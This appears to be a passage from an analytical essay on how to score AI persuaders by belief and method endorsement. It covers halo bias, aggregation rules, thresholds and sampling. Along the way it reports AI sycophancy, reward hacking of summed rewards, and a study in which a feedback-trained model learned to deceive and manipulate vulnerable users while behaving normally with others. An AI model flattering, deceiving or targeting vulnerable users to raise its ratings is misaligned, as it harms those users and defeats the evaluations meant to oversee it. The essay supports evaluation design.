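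Regret over the donation is roughly the opposite of b, and resentment of the nudge is roughly the opposite of m. If a general bad mood had driven every answer, regret should have risen along with resentment. Regret barely rose, so these participants seem to have answered the two questions separately. The evidence for this is weaker in a second analysis, which matched each person who had refused with a similar person who had consented. In that analysis, the gap in regret was 0.65 points and no longer looked like chance, although the gap in resentment was still more than twice as large.

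We can be less sure than the study's title suggests that ignoring people's refusal lowered their welfare. People chose whether to consent, and those who refused may have been less happy or more suspicious to begin with. The researchers also nudged everyone, so the study can't show how much the default changed donations. And giving £2 to a favourite charity is easy to accept. Users might find it harder to separate b from m when the AI has changed their mind about something that matters to them.

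### What a shared halo does to an average

Suppose each rating is the sum of a real judgement and the same halo. Call the user's real view of the belief B, their real view of the method M, and the halo h. Then:

b = B + h

m = M + h

(b + m)/2 = B/2 + M/2 + h

The average gives each real judgement half weight and the halo full weight. Assuming neither rating is too close to 1 to rise by the full amount, flattery that lifts h by 0.2 raises the score by 0.2, while an improvement in method that lifts M by 0.2 raises it by only 0.1. A system trained on this average would gain twice as much from the flattery as from the better method.

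Flattery is a plausible source of h. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared AI personas with different levels of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and validation. On average, participants rated the most sycophantic persona higher for respect (4.47) than the objective one (3.66). In the three experiments of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which had 3,285 participants, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged their beliefs as highly biased. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but their views became more extreme because of the one-sided choice of facts. Users also don't seem to treat flattery as a lack of objectivity. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of participants' written reflections on a sycophantic AI described it as objective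 or unbiased, compared with 8% of those on a non-sycophantic one.

Averaging two measurements usually improves reliability because independent errors partly cancel out, but a shared halo doesn't cancel. Suppose B, M and h are independent of one another and each has a variance of 1 across users. The correlation between b and m is then 0.5, which many people would take as a sign that the ratings measure reasonably different things. But the variance of the average is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5, and the halo contributes 1 of that, or two-thirds.

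Changing the weights doesn't help, because h keeps its full weight whenever the two weights add up to 1. Subtracting m from b removes h, but the difference is useless as a score because it would be highest for a persuader whose users loved the belief and hated the method.

### The crossed test

The most direct way to measure the halo in m is to use the same method for conclusions users welcome and conclusions they dislike. If users judged only the method, the average m would be the same for both. The gap between the two averages is an estimate of how much liking the conclusion raises m.

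Take the claim that a four-day week raises output. Before the conversation, researchers ask each user which answer they would prefer to be true. They then randomly assign the AI to argue that output rises or that it falls, with the same instructions, tone and number of sources either way. The topic needs decent evidence on both sides, because otherwise the AI would have to mislead people to argue one of them, and the method would no longer be the same. After a full debrief, users give m. The averages might look like this (the numbers are invented):

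| What the user hoped | AI argued that output rises | AI argued that output falls |
|---|---|---|
| Output rises | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Output falls | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Users who hoped that output rises rated the method 0.20 higher when it supported their hopes, and users who hoped that output falls rated it 0.10 higher. The average gap is 0.15. The test needs both kinds of user because the AI may have had better material for one side. Better arguments that output rises would widen the gap for the first group and narrow it by the same amount for the second, so averaging cancels their effect.

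To judge whether 0.15 is large, the researchers should repeat the test with a method they know is bad, such as inventing a study. If m falls by 0.40 when the debrief reveals that the study was invented, users are responding much more to the method than to the conclusion. If it falls by 0.10, m mostly measures how much users liked the conclusion.

The test would need about 700 users for each method to detect a gap of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, four times out of five. This assumes that ratings vary as much as the acceptability ratings in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, which had a standard deviation equivalent to about 0.24 on that scale.

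The gap may not be pure bias, because people who dislike a conclusion examine the arguments more closely and may find real flaws. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results fit this explanation. They imply that full opponents of a policy would report arguing back in their heads about 2 points more, on a 7-point scale, than full supporters. If a transcript audit finds the conversations equally sound on both sides and the gap remains, the halo is the more likely explanation. If the audit confirms the opponents' complaints, the supporters' m was too high.

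The crossed test also misses any halo that is equally strong in every group, such as one from a charming manner. To measure that, researchers could give users the same arguments with and without compliments. Compliments contain no evidence about the four-day week, so any rise in b is halo. A rise in m is harder to interpret, because users may reasonably think a friendly manner is part of a good method.

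### If the gap is large

The easiest remedy is to test every persuader on the same mix of welcome and unwelcome conclusions. This stops a persuader from scoring well just because it was given easier conclusions to argue for, though it doesn't remove the halo effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues similarly advise policymakers to illustrate a nudge with examples from across the political spectrum.

They also recommend side-by-side comparison, which helps people discount whatever is biasing them. A user could read a second conversation in which the AI used the same method to argue for the opposite conclusion, and then rate the method. Pan and colleagues' results offer some support for this. When participants rated one decision at a time, their ratings didn't reliably differ between the algorithm and the paid contractor. When they compared all four processes, 51% named the algorithm as the most impartial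 and 9% named the contractor. But the two formats asked different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

If the conclusions can't be balanced, as with a health coach that only argues against smoking, researchers can adjust m instead. With a gap of 0.15, they would subtract 0.075 from the m of users who had hoped for the conclusion and add 0.075 to the m of users who had hoped against it. They must use the hopes that users reported before the conversation, because the persuader may have changed those hopes. The adjustment corrects averages but not individual ratings, and it doesn't correct for flattery. It also assumes that the halo is about as strong for smoking as it was for the topics in the test.

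A more thorough remedy is to have outsiders rate the method from the transcript. The AI hasn't changed their minds or flattered them, but they can still like or dislike its conclusion. Ideally they wouldn't know the conclusion, since hiding the political cues removed the bias in Tannenbaum and colleagues' experiments. A whole conversation usually reveals it, though, so the panel should include equal numbers of people who welcome the conclusion and people who don't. However, outsiders can't tell whether the user minded the method. Someone who asked the AI to be blunt may be content with a conversation that looks harsh to everyone else.

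If honest and dishonest methods still get nearly the same m, the designer should stop claiming to have two measures. It would be more accurate to report b separately, alongside transcript audit results, and to label m as user satisfaction.

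## Choosing a formula

Suppose a designer has debriefed the users of three persuaders and collected both ratings. Persuader A has a b of 0.90 and an m of 0.30, so people keep the belief but mostly object to how they came to hold it. Persuader B gets 0.60 for both. Persuader C has a b of 0.35 and an m of 0.90, so people approve of its method but tend to drop the belief. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that each persuader's users all gave the same two ratings. Any of the three can rank first, depending on the formula.

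| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5b + 0.5m | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.625 | C |
| Weighted sum, 0.7 on b | 0.7b + 0.3m | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.515 | A |
| Product | b × m | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.315 | B |
| Geometric mean | √(b × m) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.56 | B |
| Minimum | the lower of b and m | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 | B |
| Gate on m at 0.50 | b if m ≥ 0.50, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | B |
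| Gate on m at 0.65 | b if m ≥ 0.65, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | C |
| Gate on b at 0.50 | m if b ≥ 0.50, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | B |
| Highest b, with a floor of 0.50 on m | b, if m ≥ 0.50 | ruled out | 0.60 | 0.35 | B |

The rules differ mainly in how much extra b makes up for a loss of m. Economists call this exchange rate the marginal rate of substitution. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) argues that nobody can properly assess a composite index without knowing the exchange rates built into it.

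### Weighted sums

A weighted sum is wb + (1 − w)m, where w is the weight on b. It reflects the value judgement that a fixed gain in belief endorsement can make up for a given objection to the method. With equal weights, a gain of 0.10 in b makes up for a loss of 0.10 in m. With a weight of 0.7 on b, a gain of 0.043 is enough. The required gain is the same whether m falls from 0.95 to 0.85 or from 0.10 to zero.

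In this example, C comes first if w is below about 0.52, and A comes first if w is higher. B never comes first, whatever the weight, because on a graph of b against m it lies slightly below the straight line between A and C. If B had scored 0.65 on both ratings, it would have been above the line and come first for weights between about 0.45 and 0.58. A designer who wants a balanced persuader therefore can't always get one by adjusting the weights. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve molecules, avoids plain averages because, when the balanced options lie below the line, maximising an average leads to an extreme option that sacrifices one property for another.

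A fixed weighting can also give quite different sets of ratings the same total, which hides what happened in a conversation. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this profile aliasing in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They change the weights during training, giving more weight to whichever rating is lagging. That wouldn't suit an evaluation, because a score from March couldn't then be compared with one from June.

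### Products and minimums

With a product, raising one endorsement adds more to the score when the other is high, and the score is zero if either is zero. The amount of one needed to offset a loss in the other therefore depends on the starting values. If m fell by 0.10, B would need 0.12 more b to keep its score, C would need only 0.04 more, and A would need a b of 1.35, which is impossible.

This sliding trade-off rate can produce very bad results at low values, even though it seems protective. Ravallion's example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010, the index switched from an ordinary average to a geometric mean, so that a country could no longer fully make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. Ravallion calculated that, under the new formula, an extra year of life expectancy was worth 51 cents of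 annual income per person in Zimbabwe, then the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest countries.

When b is low, the product also lets a small gain in b offset a large loss in m. A persuader with a b of 0.05 and an m of 0.90 has a product of 0.045, and so does one with a b of 0.10 and an m of 0.45. Someone who chose the product to protect m probably wouldn't accept that trade.

The product and the geometric mean always rank two pairs of ratings in the same order, but their averages over users can rank persuaders differently. Suppose all of one persuader's users answer 0.5 to both questions, while 30 of another's 100 users answer 1 to both and the other 70 answer 0 to both. The second persuader has the higher average product (0.30 against 0.25), but the first has the higher average geometric mean (0.50 against 0.30). The product therefore favors a persuader with a few enthusiastic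 users more than the geometric mean does. The geometric mean can also be weighted, as b^w × m^(1−w), where b is belief endorsement and m is method endorsement. B then ranks first for any w between about 0.43 and 0.63.

The minimum counts only the weaker endorsement, so if m is lower, a gain in b can't make up for a loss in m. But if b is lower, m can fall as far as b without changing the score. C's method endorsement, for example, could drop from 0.90 to 0.35. The minimum also doesn't correct for the halo effect. If flattery raises both ratings by 0.2, the minimum rises by 0.2, as the average does.

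### Gates and floors

A gate on m reflects the view that some methods are unacceptable however happy people are with the result. Once m passes the threshold, further increases in m do not raise the score. The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of weight in a weighted sum, since A ranks first with a threshold of 0.30 or lower, B with 0.50 and C with 0.65.

A plain gate gives the same zero to two very different conversations: the smoker's, with its invented prognosis, and the manager's fair one about the four-day week, whose conclusion he later rejected. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, use a gate that separates such cases. They work with a primary reward, such as whether a maths answer is correct, and secondary rewards, such as brevity, that count only if the primary one is satisfied. If we make m primary, and let g be 1 when m reaches the threshold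 and 0 when it doesn't, their formula becomes:

score = g(1 + λb)/(1 + λ)

With λ set to 1, the manager's conversation scores 0.5 and the smoker's scores 0. At a threshold of 0.50, A gets 0, B gets 0.80 and C gets 0.675. A larger λ makes b count for more. The value judgement is that a fair conversation is worth something even if the user ends up unconvinced. The designer must decide which rating is primary, and Li and colleagues leave open what to do when neither deserves priority.

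With a gate on b, the score is m if the user stands by the belief and zero otherwise. This could suit a discussion partner meant mainly to treat people fairly, if its designer also wants to avoid leaving them with beliefs they soon regret. But the manager's conversation scores zero, and deceived users often pass the gate because planted beliefs can survive a retraction.

The last rule is to pick the persuader with the highest b among those whose average m reaches a floor. For A, B and C, this works like a gate. The two differ when users disagree, because a gate applies to each user and a floor applies to the average. An average m of 0.50 could mean half the users fully approved and the other half felt thoroughly mistreated. A designer who wants to protect individuals could instead require, say, that 95% of users give an m of at least 0.50. A floor has the advantage of keeping b and m in their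 own units, so nobody has to interpret a blended number.

### Combining each user's answers before averaging

So far, every user of a persuader has given the same answers. Now suppose two persuaders each have 100 users, who answer yes (1) or no (0) to each question.

| | Endorse both | Only the belief | Only the method | Neither | Average b | Average m | Joint endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
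| First persuader | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Second persuader | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

Any formula applied to the two averages gives both persuaders the same score, because their averages are identical, even though the first persuader treated half of its users well and the second gave every user something to object to. The development researchers Alkire and Foster similarly criticized the original Human Development Index for giving countries with the same average achievements the same value, however unequal their citizens were.

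Applying the formula to each user's pair of answers and then averaging the results solves this. The product, the minimum and a gate on m then all give 0.50 for the first persuader and 0 for the second, which are the joint endorsement rates. A weighted sum gives 0.50 for both persuaders whether we average before or after applying it, so it can't distinguish them.

For the product, we can say exactly what the averages miss:

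average of (b × m) = (average b) × (average m) + covariance of b and m

The covariance measures how much the two ratings rise and fall together across users. Here the product of the averages is 0.25 for both persuaders, but the covariance is +0.25 for the first and −0.25 for the second. A halo can also raise a score through the covariance. If some users feel generally warm towards the AI and others generally cold, the covariance and the average product both go up, even if neither rating's average changes.

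The ranking of A, B and C is less certain if users of the same persuader can differ in what they endorse. If we read the ratings as the percentages of users who endorse the belief and the method, the percentage who endorse both could be anywhere from 20% to 30% for A, 20% to 60% for B, and 25% to 35% for C. B could therefore be the best of the three by a wide margin, or the worst.

### The log-sigmoid sum

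Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found a way to make a sum behave like an "and" in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They designed it for a different kind of rating, the output of a reward model. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of AI responses and gives each response a number, r, with no upper or lower limit. Separate models can rate separate properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

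For each property, the designer picks a reference response that counts as good enough, with reward r_ref. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the gap between r and r_ref into the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference. The transformed reward is the logarithm of this probability:

log σ(r − r_ref)

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. So if people's judgements of each property are independent once the response is fixed, the sum over all the properties is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect.

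Wang and colleagues compare a response with a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on both properties with one that has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same total, but after the transformation the balanced response is ahead by 0.81 to 0.45. The references also replace the weights. If the reference for one property is easier to beat, that property stops mattering sooner and training concentrates on the other. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers counted a response as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both. The transformed sum outperformed every weighted sum they tried.

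If we treat the ratings b and m as probabilities, log b + log m ranks conversations in the same order as their product, but a single rating of 0 makes the average minus infinity. If we instead put each rating through the sigmoid with 0.5 as the reference, the score barely requires both ratings to be high, because the curve is nearly straight over such a short range. C then ranks first, as it does with equal weights. Multiplying each rating's gap from 0.5 by 4 before applying the sigmoid bends the curve enough to rank B first.

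Li and colleagues point out that with yes-or-no answers, the log-sigmoid sum ranks everything exactly as a plain sum does, because each "no" lowers the score by the same amount whatever the other answer is. Their training runs with the two rules gave the same results apart from random variation. The independence assumption is also doubtful for b and m, because one user gives both answers and the same halo effect can influence both. Counting the users who endorse both the belief and the method avoids this assumption.

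In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) developed a related method that can treat the two ratings differently. It adjusts a reward so that shortfalls below a threshold count extra and gains above it count for less and less. They applied it only to the harmlessness reward and added the helpfulness reward unchanged. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons.

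A designer could transform m in the same way and leave b alone. With a threshold of 0.50 and the penalty that Maura-Rivero and colleagues found worked best, which doubles any shortfall, A gets 0.50, B gets 0.695 and C gets 0.686. Below the threshold, offsetting a 0.10 drop in m takes a 0.20 rise in b. This is a softened gate, which penalizes bad methods heavily without ruling them out.

### Endorsement as a constraint

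Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper about AI systems that change what people want, keep endorsement out of the score. The system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being, and endorsement limits how it may do so. Let τ be the whole course of the interaction and θ_T the person's preferences at the end of it. D(τ; θ_T) is how dissatisfied the person is when looking back with those final preferences, and it is high if they would rather things had gone some other way that was readily available. The constraint is:

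D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

The tolerance, ε, is how much regret the designers will accept. If we measured dissatisfaction as 1 − m, a tolerance of 0.4 would set a floor of 0.6 on m. Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint to the interaction as it actually went, so the floor would hold for each user, not just on average. They leave open how to measure dissatisfaction and how large the tolerance should be.

The difficulty is that the person looks back with preferences the AI helped to form. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) illustrates this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy material, but whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist who wants to see it all the time. A system that maximises Bob's final verdict would do best to convert him. Kanwal and Tran's constraint wouldn't prevent this, because the converted Bob has no regrets.

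Using Bob's original preferences would solve the problem in this case, but it would also rule out changes that people come to value for good reasons. Another option is to require that both versions of Bob prefer having the AI to not having it. In his case, the only AI policy that meets this requirement is doing nothing.

A debrief reduces the problem for factual beliefs, as the chemtrails participant's change of mind suggests. It is less clear what a debrief could correct if an AI had changed someone's values.

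Two of Kanwal and Tran's other constraints don't depend on the person's approval. One requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences don't increase on average. This is close to what a transcript audit checks, and a similar rule for persuaders would have ruled out the chemtrails conversation whatever the participant thought of it. The other limits how far and how fast a system can shift someone's preferences. If applied to beliefs, it would restrain honest debunkers as much as liars.

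### When to allow trade-offs

A health coach that nags might get a b of 0.90 because its users are glad they quit smoking, but an m of 0.45 because they found the reminders tiresome. With a gate at 0.50, it scores zero, the same as a coach that invents a prognosis, even though mild annoyance is much less serious than manipulation. If one user answers 4 out of 10 instead of 5, perhaps because she is tired, her conversation's score drops from 0.90 to zero. With equal weights, it would fall by only 0.05. Since ratings are noisy and many objections are minor, there is a good case for allowing trade-offs, so that the score reflects the size of an objection.

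One reason to use a gate on m is that deception can raise b, and in a weighted sum the higher b helps offset the user's objection to the deception. Suppose the coach that invents a prognosis gets a b of 0.95 and an m of 0.10, while an honest coach gets 0.55 and 0.85. With a weight of 0.7 on b and 0.3 on m, the dishonest coach wins by 0.695 to 0.64. The honest coach would win with equal weights, but at some weights where it wins narrowly, a slightly more convincing lie could put the dishonest coach ahead. A gate that requires an m of at least 0.50 would exclude the dishonest coach however high its b.

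Some evidence from other tasks suggests that sums let bad cases through. *FACES* (2026), a study of AI conversations that offer emotional support, used four rules to select roughly the best quarter of a set of candidate responses. Critical failures occurred in 2.4% of the responses selected by weighted sum and in none of those selected by the geometric mean, the minimum or a gate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training AI agents, describes the same weakness. Because each part of a sum is rewarded independently, an agent earned points for citing sources and keeping costs down even when its answer was wrong.

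Trade-offs are appropriate when differences in m mostly reflect style, such as bluntness or repetition. That is most likely when the transcripts have already passed an audit and the users asked for help changing their minds. A gate is better when a low m may reflect lies, hidden goals or pressure, especially if users never agreed to be persuaded. A gate is also safer when the score will be used in training, because a system can search for any trade-off the formula allows.

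Designers can also use both. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) does this for AI search, with a geometric mean for bottom-line requirements such as factual consistency and a weighted average for everything else. A persuader's score could similarly require a clean audit and an m of at least 0.50, then apply a weighted sum to the persuaders that pass. That would eliminate A, and would rank B above C only if b had more than about 55% of the weight.

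## Setting thresholds and counting users who were not persuaded

Someone who rates a statement at 50 both before and after a conversation has no new belief to endorse. She can still answer the b question, but she would be endorsing a view she already held, and the persuader deserves no credit for that. Her m is still meaningful because she can judge how the AI tried to change her mind even though it failed. A designer should therefore collect m from everyone, but needs a rule for b for users whose ratings didn't change.

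The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose persuader P changes the beliefs of 80 of its 100 users, and 60 of those 80 endorse both the new belief and the method. Persuader Q changes the beliefs of only 10 of its 100 users, but all 10 endorse both.

| Treatment of unmoved users | P | Q | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60/80 = 0.75 | 10/10 = 1.00 | Q |
| Count them as zero | 60/100 = 0.60 | 10/100 = 0.10 | P |
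| Count them as neutral, and subtract k for each user moved without endorsing both | (60 − 20k)/100 | 0.10 | P, until k exceeds 2.5 |

Leaving out unmoved users puts Q first, although Q changed almost nobody's mind. Counting them as zero puts P far ahead, but it treats the 20 people P moved without winning their endorsement the same as the 20 it left alone. Talking someone into a belief she later rejects, or using a method she objects to, is usually worse than failing to persuade her, so the score includes a penalty, k, for these cases. When k is 1, P leads by 0.40 to 0.10. At 2.5 they tie, and at 3 P scores zero, the same as a system that never persuades anyone.

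Choosing k directly is hard, but we can derive it from a confidence threshold, t. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes grading factual answers with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake, so that answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. If we set k to t/(1 − t), changing someone's mind has a positive expected score only if the chance that she will endorse the change is above t. A k of 1 corresponds to a t of 50%, 2.5 to about 71%, and 9 to 90%. (P changes the minds of 70 more users than Q, and 50 of those 70, also about 71%, endorse both the belief and the method.) The paper recommends telling the system t in advance, because no single system does best at every unstated t. Similarly, anyone comparing persuaders should publish k before the test.

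These rules also need a definition of "moved". In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 16% of the people who talked to the debunker moved at least 40 points in its direction, compared with 7% for the promoter. The promoter produced more of the small shifts, so a low cutoff could put it ahead, while a 40-point cutoff would favor the debunker. It is best to fix one cutoff beforehand and also show the score at a few others.

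### Why persuaded users are a biased sample

Randomly assigning users to P or Q makes the two groups alike on average, but the users whom P persuaded still differ from those whom Q persuaded. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains the problem with an imaginary civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose researchers compare only students whose interest in politics is low after the class. The class has already raised the interest of the students who were easiest to interest, so those left in its low-interest group are the hardest to interest. They may vote less than low-interest students who never took the class, even if the class made no one less likely to vote. Of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals, 35 made this mistake by conditioning on something the treatment could have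 affected.

The comparison between 1.00 and 0.75 has the same flaw. Perhaps 10 in every 100 users are easygoing people who would endorse almost any conversation, and Q persuades only them. P persuades the same 10, who all endorse both the belief and the method, but it also persuades 70 warier people, of whom 50 endorse both. P then does as well as Q with the easygoing users, and its score is lower only because it persuaded other people too. This can happen without Q deliberately picking easy users, if Q is too weak to persuade anyone else.

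People differ a lot in how easily an AI moves them. Costello and colleagues estimated the gap between what a person's belief would be after promotion and after debunking. It was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. Trust in AI was among the strongest predictors, and it could easily raise m as well.

*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) describes three ways to handle an outcome that some people don't have. Its example is an experiment in which researchers emailed election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names and compared how friendly the replies were. About a third of the officials never replied.

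One remedy is to calculate the best and worst cases for officials who would have replied to either name. In Coppock's reanalysis, the effect of a Latino name on friendliness could then have been anything from −66 to +65 percentage points. The same calculation doesn't help with P and Q either. Even if we assume P could have moved everyone Q moved, those 10 people might all be among P's 60 endorsers or all among the 20 who didn't endorse both, so P's endorsement rate for them could be anything from 0 to 1.

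Another remedy is to identify people who would have replied either way, which requires an assumption nobody can check. The last remedy is to count a missing reply as "not friendly", which gives everyone an outcome and keeps the benefit of random assignment. Scoring all users, with or without the penalty, is the equivalent for persuaders and the best basis for ranking them. The rate among persuaded users is still worth reporting as a description of each system, but a difference in that rate doesn't show which system treats people better.

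Dropping conversations can also have a large effect. Costello and colleagues compared how far debunking shifted participants' willingness to post away from conspiracies with how far promotion shifted it towards them. The shift after debunking was about 3 times as large when they counted only conversations in which the AI followed instructions, but 28 times as large in the full sample, mainly because GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote a conspiracy. A score should include such refusals, because refusing to mislead users is part of how a system treats them.

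Designers who want to compare kinds of user should group them by their answers to questions asked before the conversation, such as how much they trust AI. But asking beforehand can change how people respond to the treatment, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*.

### Users who skip the debrief

A user who leaves before the debrief gives neither b nor m. If angry users are more likely to leave, the remaining ratings will make the persuader look better than it is. If bored users leave, the remaining ratings could be too high or too low.

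Paid experiments usually lose few participants, but the losses can differ between conditions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants gave no final rating, and the rate differed between conditions in two of four studies. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people dropped out of the AI debunking group, compared with 3 from a group that chatted about something irrelevant and none from a group that read a list of facts. The researchers counted the dropouts as unmoved. They then checked the result by discarding the most extreme answers from the groups with fewer dropouts until every group had lost the same share, and the main effects remained.

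Counting dropouts as unmoved is reasonable for belief, but method endorsement (m) has no such neutral value, so calculating its highest and lowest possible values is safer. Suppose 70 of 100 users complete the debrief and 56 of them approve of the method, which is 80%. True approval would be 56% if all 30 missing users disapproved and 86% if they all approved. With a threshold of 70%, the persuader could therefore pass or fail. Paying a random selection of the missing users to come back would narrow the range.

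Designers can safely exclude people who left before the AI wrote anything, because the persuader can't have driven them away. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, 19.3% of participants left before giving an outcome rating, but most of them had never had a conversation.

### Sampling error at the threshold

Suppose a persuader passes if at least 70% of its users approve of the method (m of 0.50 or more). If the designer tests 100 users and checks whether at least 70 approve, a persuader whose true approval rate is 65% will pass about one time in six.

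To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 70%, the observed rate has to be higher than that, by an amount that depends on the number of users, n:

required rate = 0.70 + 1.645 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / n)

With 100 users, the required rate is about 77.5%, so at least 78 must approve. With 1,000 users, it is about 72.4%, or at least 724 users. This is the same as requiring the lower end of a one-sided Wilson interval, a standard method explained in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, to be at least 70%.

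Small tests also reject many good persuaders. A persuader with a true approval rate of 75% has only about a 29% chance of getting approval from at least 78 of 100 users, but about a 97% chance of getting it from at least 724 of 1,000. A designer who can test only 100 users has to choose between letting some bad persuaders through and rejecting many good ones.

The more familiar error bars, based on the central limit theorem, are too narrow for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 data points in which intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. These error bars are also misleading when approval is close to 0% or 100%. If all 20 users in a pilot approve, the familiar formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson lower limit is 88%.

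Bowyer and colleagues also warn about clustered data, which matters here because users who discuss the same topic tend to give similar ratings. If 100 users are spread evenly over ten topics and ratings within a topic have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 53 independent users, so the required rate rises to about 80%.

### Gates on users and gates on averages

Surveying more users does not reduce the error rate that noise causes when a gate applies to each user's rating. Suppose each user's considered view of a method is 0.60, but their answers vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.15. A gate at 0.50 on each rating will then fail about a quarter of users, however many are surveyed. A gate on the system's average is much less affected, because the standard deviation of an average of 100 such ratings is only about 0.015. Noise also lets some users who truly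 disapprove pass an individual gate, but the two kinds of error would cancel out only by chance. Asking each user three questions about m and averaging the answers would cut the failures from a quarter to about 12%, if the errors are independent.

Rating style causes a similar difference. Some people never give more than 7 out of 10, so they would fail an individual gate at 0.75 even after the best conversation. In an average, strict and generous raters partly offset each other, and random assignment gives every persuader a similar mix. The average can still mislead if one system's users come from a country where people rate more generously. Adding a yes-or-no question, such as "Was this an acceptable way to try to change your mind?", avoids having to decide what a 6 means.

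An average of 0.81 can include 10 users in 100 who give the method zero. A threshold on the average therefore needs a second limit, for instance that no more than 5% of users rate the method below 0.20. This limit also needs a margin for error. To be 95% confident that the true share is below 5%, the designer can accept at most one such rating in a sample of 100 users, or 38 in a sample of 1,000.

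### What should move the threshold

The threshold should be stricter when the stakes are higher. A persuader that discusses whether to stop taking a medicine can do more damage than one that argues about the four-day week. Doctors face a similar problem when they judge whether a patient is capable of making a decision. Bioethics teaching slides from the US National Institutes of Health explain that a patient's abilities come in degrees but the verdict is yes or no, and that the threshold depends on context, especially risk and benefit. Higher stakes are also a reason to raise k. But a strict threshold can do harm when persuasion could save lives. If it rejects a decent anti-smoking coach, some people the coach would have helped to quit will keep smoking.

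Prior consent can justify a looser threshold, but only for methods the user had in mind. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there under invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The users had clearly asked for persuasion, but the forum's rules banned AI comments, and its moderators called the experiment manipulation. Similarly, someone who has asked an AI to challenge her bluntly has less reason to complain about bluntness, but she hasn't agreed to let it invent a prognosis.

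A user could agree beforehand to deception in general terms. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) recommends telling volunteers before a study that researchers will mislead them about some part of it, without saying which part. The paper argues that a debrief can't replace this consent, just as compensation doesn't cancel the violation of someone's rights. A high method endorsement score (m) after the debrief is therefore not permission to deceive the next user.

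Vulnerable users need separate treatment, because a stricter threshold may not protect them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on ratings from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to manipulate them and behave normally with everyone else. If that 2% all gave an m of zero and everyone else gave 0.80, the average would still be 0.784, and a random sample of 100 people would include no vulnerable users about 13% of the time. Vulnerable users' m might well be high, because those in the experiment rewarded the harmful answers. A designer should recruit extra users from groups likely to be vulnerable, report their results separately, and rely more on the transcript audit than on their approval.

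### Who should set it

The developer of a persuader has an interest in a low threshold, so it shouldn't have the final say. An ethics board is more independent, but may not share the views of the people affected. In the Reddit case, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal and declined to block publication, while the moderators thought the researchers had acted unacceptably.

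US rules for emergency research let researchers enrol patients without consent when they are too ill to give it and treatment can't wait. Researchers must first consult the community, and a review board then decides. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) reviewed surveys of 42,448 people from these consultations. The regulator has never said how much approval is enough, and measured approval depends heavily on the question asked. Only 58.4% approved of the practice in principle, while 73.0% would accept being enrolled themselves and 86.5% would accept a trial in their community. Some of the spread may arise because different surveys asked different questions. Even so, a 70% threshold means little unless the wording of the question is also fixed.

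The surveys also underrepresented African Americans, who made up 29.3% of trial participants whose race was known but 16.4% of survey respondents. Approval was lower in surveys that included more African Americans. If the people surveyed about a persuader differ from the people it will talk to, the designer should at least reweight the survey answers.

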